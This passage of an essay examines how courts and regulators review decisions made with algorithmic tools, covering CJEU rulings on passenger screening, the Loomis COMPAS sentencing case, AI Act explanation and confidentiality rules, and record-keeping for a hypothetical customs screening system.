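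The judgment cites figures for 2018 and 2019 showing that human review found at least five of every six people flagged by the software to be wrong matches. The CJEU therefore required units to give their staff clear and objective criteria for deciding whether a match is sound. Units must also keep records so that others can check the review. If the software and the human reviewer disagree, the authorities should prefer the human result where relevant.

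Before any lawsuit, the authorities don't have to reveal the criteria to the traveller, but the traveller must be able to understand how the criteria and the program work well enough to decide whether to sue. In a lawsuit, the court must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the program applies them. The traveller must be able to examine the same material, except where this would threaten state security.

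Under this approach, the customs authority could at first say only that it considers an importer's history, the declared value and the route. A judge could later see the list of flagged routes and the reason for a listing. If the informant's report involved state security, the importer might never see it. Even then, the CJEU held in *ZZ*, a 2013 case about a man whom Britain refused entry, that the person must learn the essence of the grounds, though not necessarily the evidence. An officer's screen should therefore include a statement of the grounds that the officer can safely repeat.

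These rights help only people who know the software singled them out. A traveller whom officers question at the gate may think the check is random, and a driver on the American watchlist is not supposed to find out.

### A proprietary score in a Wisconsin court

American courts have been more willing to accept a score that nobody outside the company can examine. Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (Supreme Court of Wisconsin, 2016) describes how a COMPAS assessment, the proprietary estimate of reoffending that Rudin criticises, then became part of the case.

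COMPAS rated Loomis high-risk on all three of its scales. His COMPAS report warned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender went to prison. The prosecutor nevertheless called the scores factors in determining the sentence, and the judge mentioned them when ruling out probation. Loomis received consecutive sentences totalling 11 years, six of them in confinement.

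Loomis argued that he could not test the score's accuracy because its method was proprietary. An expert witness testified that the court didn't know how COMPAS compared Loomis with other people, or even whether those people lived in Wisconsin. The judge replied that the score had only corroborated other findings and that the sentence would have been the same without it.

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the answers and public records that went into the score, even though he couldn't see how COMPAS weighed them. Such a check would help a defendant whose file listed someone else's conviction, but not one whom the model compared with the wrong population, which was the expert's concern.

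The court did set limits, which the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) quotes. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A score may not be the determining factor in deciding whether an offender can safely live under supervision. Judges must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Every report with a COMPAS score has to carry a written notice, which warns that:

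- the company has relied on its proprietary rights to withhold how it weighs factors and calculates scores
- the scores come from group data and can't identify a particular high-risk person
- some studies question whether the tool rates minority offenders as high-risk disproportionately often
- nobody had yet validated the tool on people in Wisconsin
- its developers designed it for the prison and probation service, not for sentencing.

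Like the general disclaimers discussed earlier, these warnings don't let a judge tell whether a particular score is wrong. There is also a specific reason to doubt them here, because the report on Loomis already carried a warning against using it as the prosecutor did.

The duty to give independent reasons is more useful because a higher court can check those reasons without understanding COMPAS. But a judge who has seen a high score may unknowingly give more weight to other facts that support it. A judge could guard against this by writing down a provisional sentence before opening the assessment, much as the customs officer could record a first judgement.

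The judges reviewing the case had little more information than the sentencing judge. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the outcome but wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The judges had asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers, and the court had turned down the company's request to file a brief. The company kept the weights secret at every stage of the Wisconsin case. Under the later Dun & Bradstreet ruling, a European court could have demanded to see them in private if the decision had counted as automated.

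### Explanations when a person decides

Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions like the one about Loomis, in which a person decides with the help of software. The European Commission's *Article 86* gives affected people a right to get from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies if the deployer based the decision on a high-risk system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

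There are several exceptions:

- The article covers only the uses listed in Annex III, so it leaves out many medical devices, which are high-risk under Annex I.
- It also leaves out systems used in critical infrastructure, one of the Annex III categories.
- EU law, or national law that complies with it, can restrict the right, and a country might do this for policing.
- It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so the GDPR comes first for solely automated decisions.

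The duty falls on the deployer, who may know little about the model. A deployer could probably comply without seeing the provider's weights by describing what the system recommended, which facts mattered and what the official did with the recommendation. The customs authority might tell an importer: "Our software recommended an inspection, partly because your firm is new. An officer confirmed this in the company register and agreed." The second sentence of that explanation describes the decision rather than the model, and only the officer can supply it.

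Article 86 doesn't mention trade secrets and has no equivalent of the CJEU's procedure for sending a disputed secret to a reviewer. A court might borrow that procedure, but until one does, a deployer and an affected person who disagree about what "meaningful" requires have no obvious way to settle the dispute confidentially.

The start date is also uncertain. Article 86 is in Chapter IX of the Act, most of which began to apply on 2 August 2026. But the rules on high-risk systems in Chapter III, including the test for which systems are high-risk, will not apply to Annex III uses until December 2027. Read literally, the Act already gives people a right to an explanation. A deployer could reply that no system is legally high-risk until the test applies. Few people seem likely to win explanations before December 2027.

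### How regulators keep what they learn

Article 78 of the AI Act governs regulators' access to confidential material. Everyone involved in applying the Act must protect trade secrets, source code, classified information, security interests and the conduct of criminal or administrative proceedings. Regulators may request only what is strictly necessary to assess a risk and use their powers. They must secure the data and delete it when they no longer need it.

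Gauci's complaint that companies can use the "strictly necessary" test to delay an investigation applies especially to source code. Under Article 74, a regulator can get a high-risk system's code only if it needs the code to check compliance, and if testing and the provider's documents have proved insufficient. This order is reasonable, because a regulator can learn more about the customs system by submitting a hundred test shipments than by reading its software. But a provider can delay access to the code for a long time by supplying poor documents slowly.

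If a police, immigration or asylum authority is itself the provider of a high-risk system for biometrics, law enforcement or migration, the technical documentation stays on the authority's premises. The regulator can demand immediate access or a copy, but only staff with the right security clearance may read it. This rule doesn't apply if the authority bought the system from a company, in which case the company holds the documentation.

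Regulators may also share confidential information with one another. If the information concerns a system that police or border authorities use, and disclosing it would endanger security, they must first consult the deployer and the regulator that provided the information. These exchanges exclude sensitive operational data. A regulator in one country could therefore learn that a screening tool has a high error rate in another country without learning about the investigations in which the errors occurred.

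The clearance rule makes leaks less likely but also reduces the number of people who can do the work. A small regulator may have a lawyer with clearance and a machine-learning specialist without it. Unless the regulator clears the specialist too, the lawyer will have to read the technical documentation without expert help.

### Whether confidential review works

Margoni and King call such arrangements authority-mediated trade secrecy. Supporters can point out that a reviewer can check more than an affected person can. The woman in Austria had one score and one refusal, while a reviewer with the firm's records could recalculate her score, test whether the secret was genuine, and look for the same contradiction in thousands of other files. Far fewer people would also learn the secret than if the firm had to tell every applicant.

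The most obvious obstacle is a lack of expertise. The Austrian court had to appoint an expert before it could say what the firm should disclose, and the Wisconsin judges never got a proper account of COMPAS. Courts can solve this by paying for experts, at least when the secret is a formula. Zero-knowledge proofs could help confirm that a firm used the model it says it used.

Delay is harder to fix. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling that the firm had broken the law and the CJEU's judgment. In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU also ruled more than five years after the woman complained to the data-protection authority. Neither judgment ended the dispute, because both cases then went back to a national court.

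Regulators can check a random sample of files instead of waiting for complaints or reading every file. If 1 in 20 recommendations wrongly treats an old firm as new, a random sample of 60 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such case (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). For a fault that affects 1 in 1,000, the chance is only 6 per cent. Sampling therefore works well for finding common faults but is likely to miss rare ones, so people with unusual cases still need to be able to complain.

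When the material is classified, the most serious objection is that there is no opposing party. A judge who hears only the agency may not think to ask whether two reports came from the same dock foreman. British courts use special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who argue for the excluded person in closed hearings. Once they have seen the secret material, they generally can't discuss the case with that person without permission. A special advocate could question whether the two reports had separate sources, but generally couldn't ask the importer whether the foreman had a grudge.

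Reviewers can also be too trusting. Vienna's city council accepted the credit firm's explanation although nothing had changed since a court found it inadequate. The German data-protection authority rejected the complaint about SCHUFA, saying nobody had established a breach. The CJEU held that such decisions are subject to full judicial review, so people who can afford to keep litigating can have a court re-examine the substance, not just whether the authority handled the complaint.

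Confidential review therefore looks most dependable for trade secrets, where a court can hire an expert and admit both sides' lawyers. It is weaker for a single classified report. Either way, it is too slow to help an officer who must decide the same day whether to open a container.

### What the operator must be able to pass on

A reviewer can examine a decision only if the evidence of how it was made still exists. Models change, analysts add and remove flagged routes, and databases get corrected. If the customs authority scores the shipment again a year later, the score may be 5, and nobody will know whether the officer saw a 7. The officer can't preserve the secret parts, but the system can save them and add an identifier for the saved copy to the officer's record.

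| Saved with the decision | Officer | Importer | Court or cleared reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs and the score of 7 | Sees both | Sees the inputs unless restricted | Sees both |
| What the screen displayed | Sees it | Sees a summary | Sees an exact copy |
| The version of the formula and of the route list | Has an identifier | Doesn't see it | Can open both |
| The informant's report | Has an identifier | Learns the essence of the grounds, if the law requires it | Can open it, subject to national law |
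| The officer's first judgement, checks and reasons | Writes them | Sees the main ones | Sees them all |

The copy of the screen matters because the officer may have relied on an incomplete or wrong explanation. Without the copy, a reviewer could find that the formula worked correctly and miss that the officer had read a misleading note.

Software can fill in every row except the last. If the officer writes only "The system recommended it", a reviewer can't tell whether the officer exercised any judgement, and has some evidence that the score was the real decision. A useful entry might read: "Importer registered in March, confirmed in the company register. Invoice price unexplained. Route restricted; queried, no reply by 3 p.m." This takes perhaps a minute to write, and a reviewer can see from it that the officer checked two of the three reasons and had to take the third on trust.
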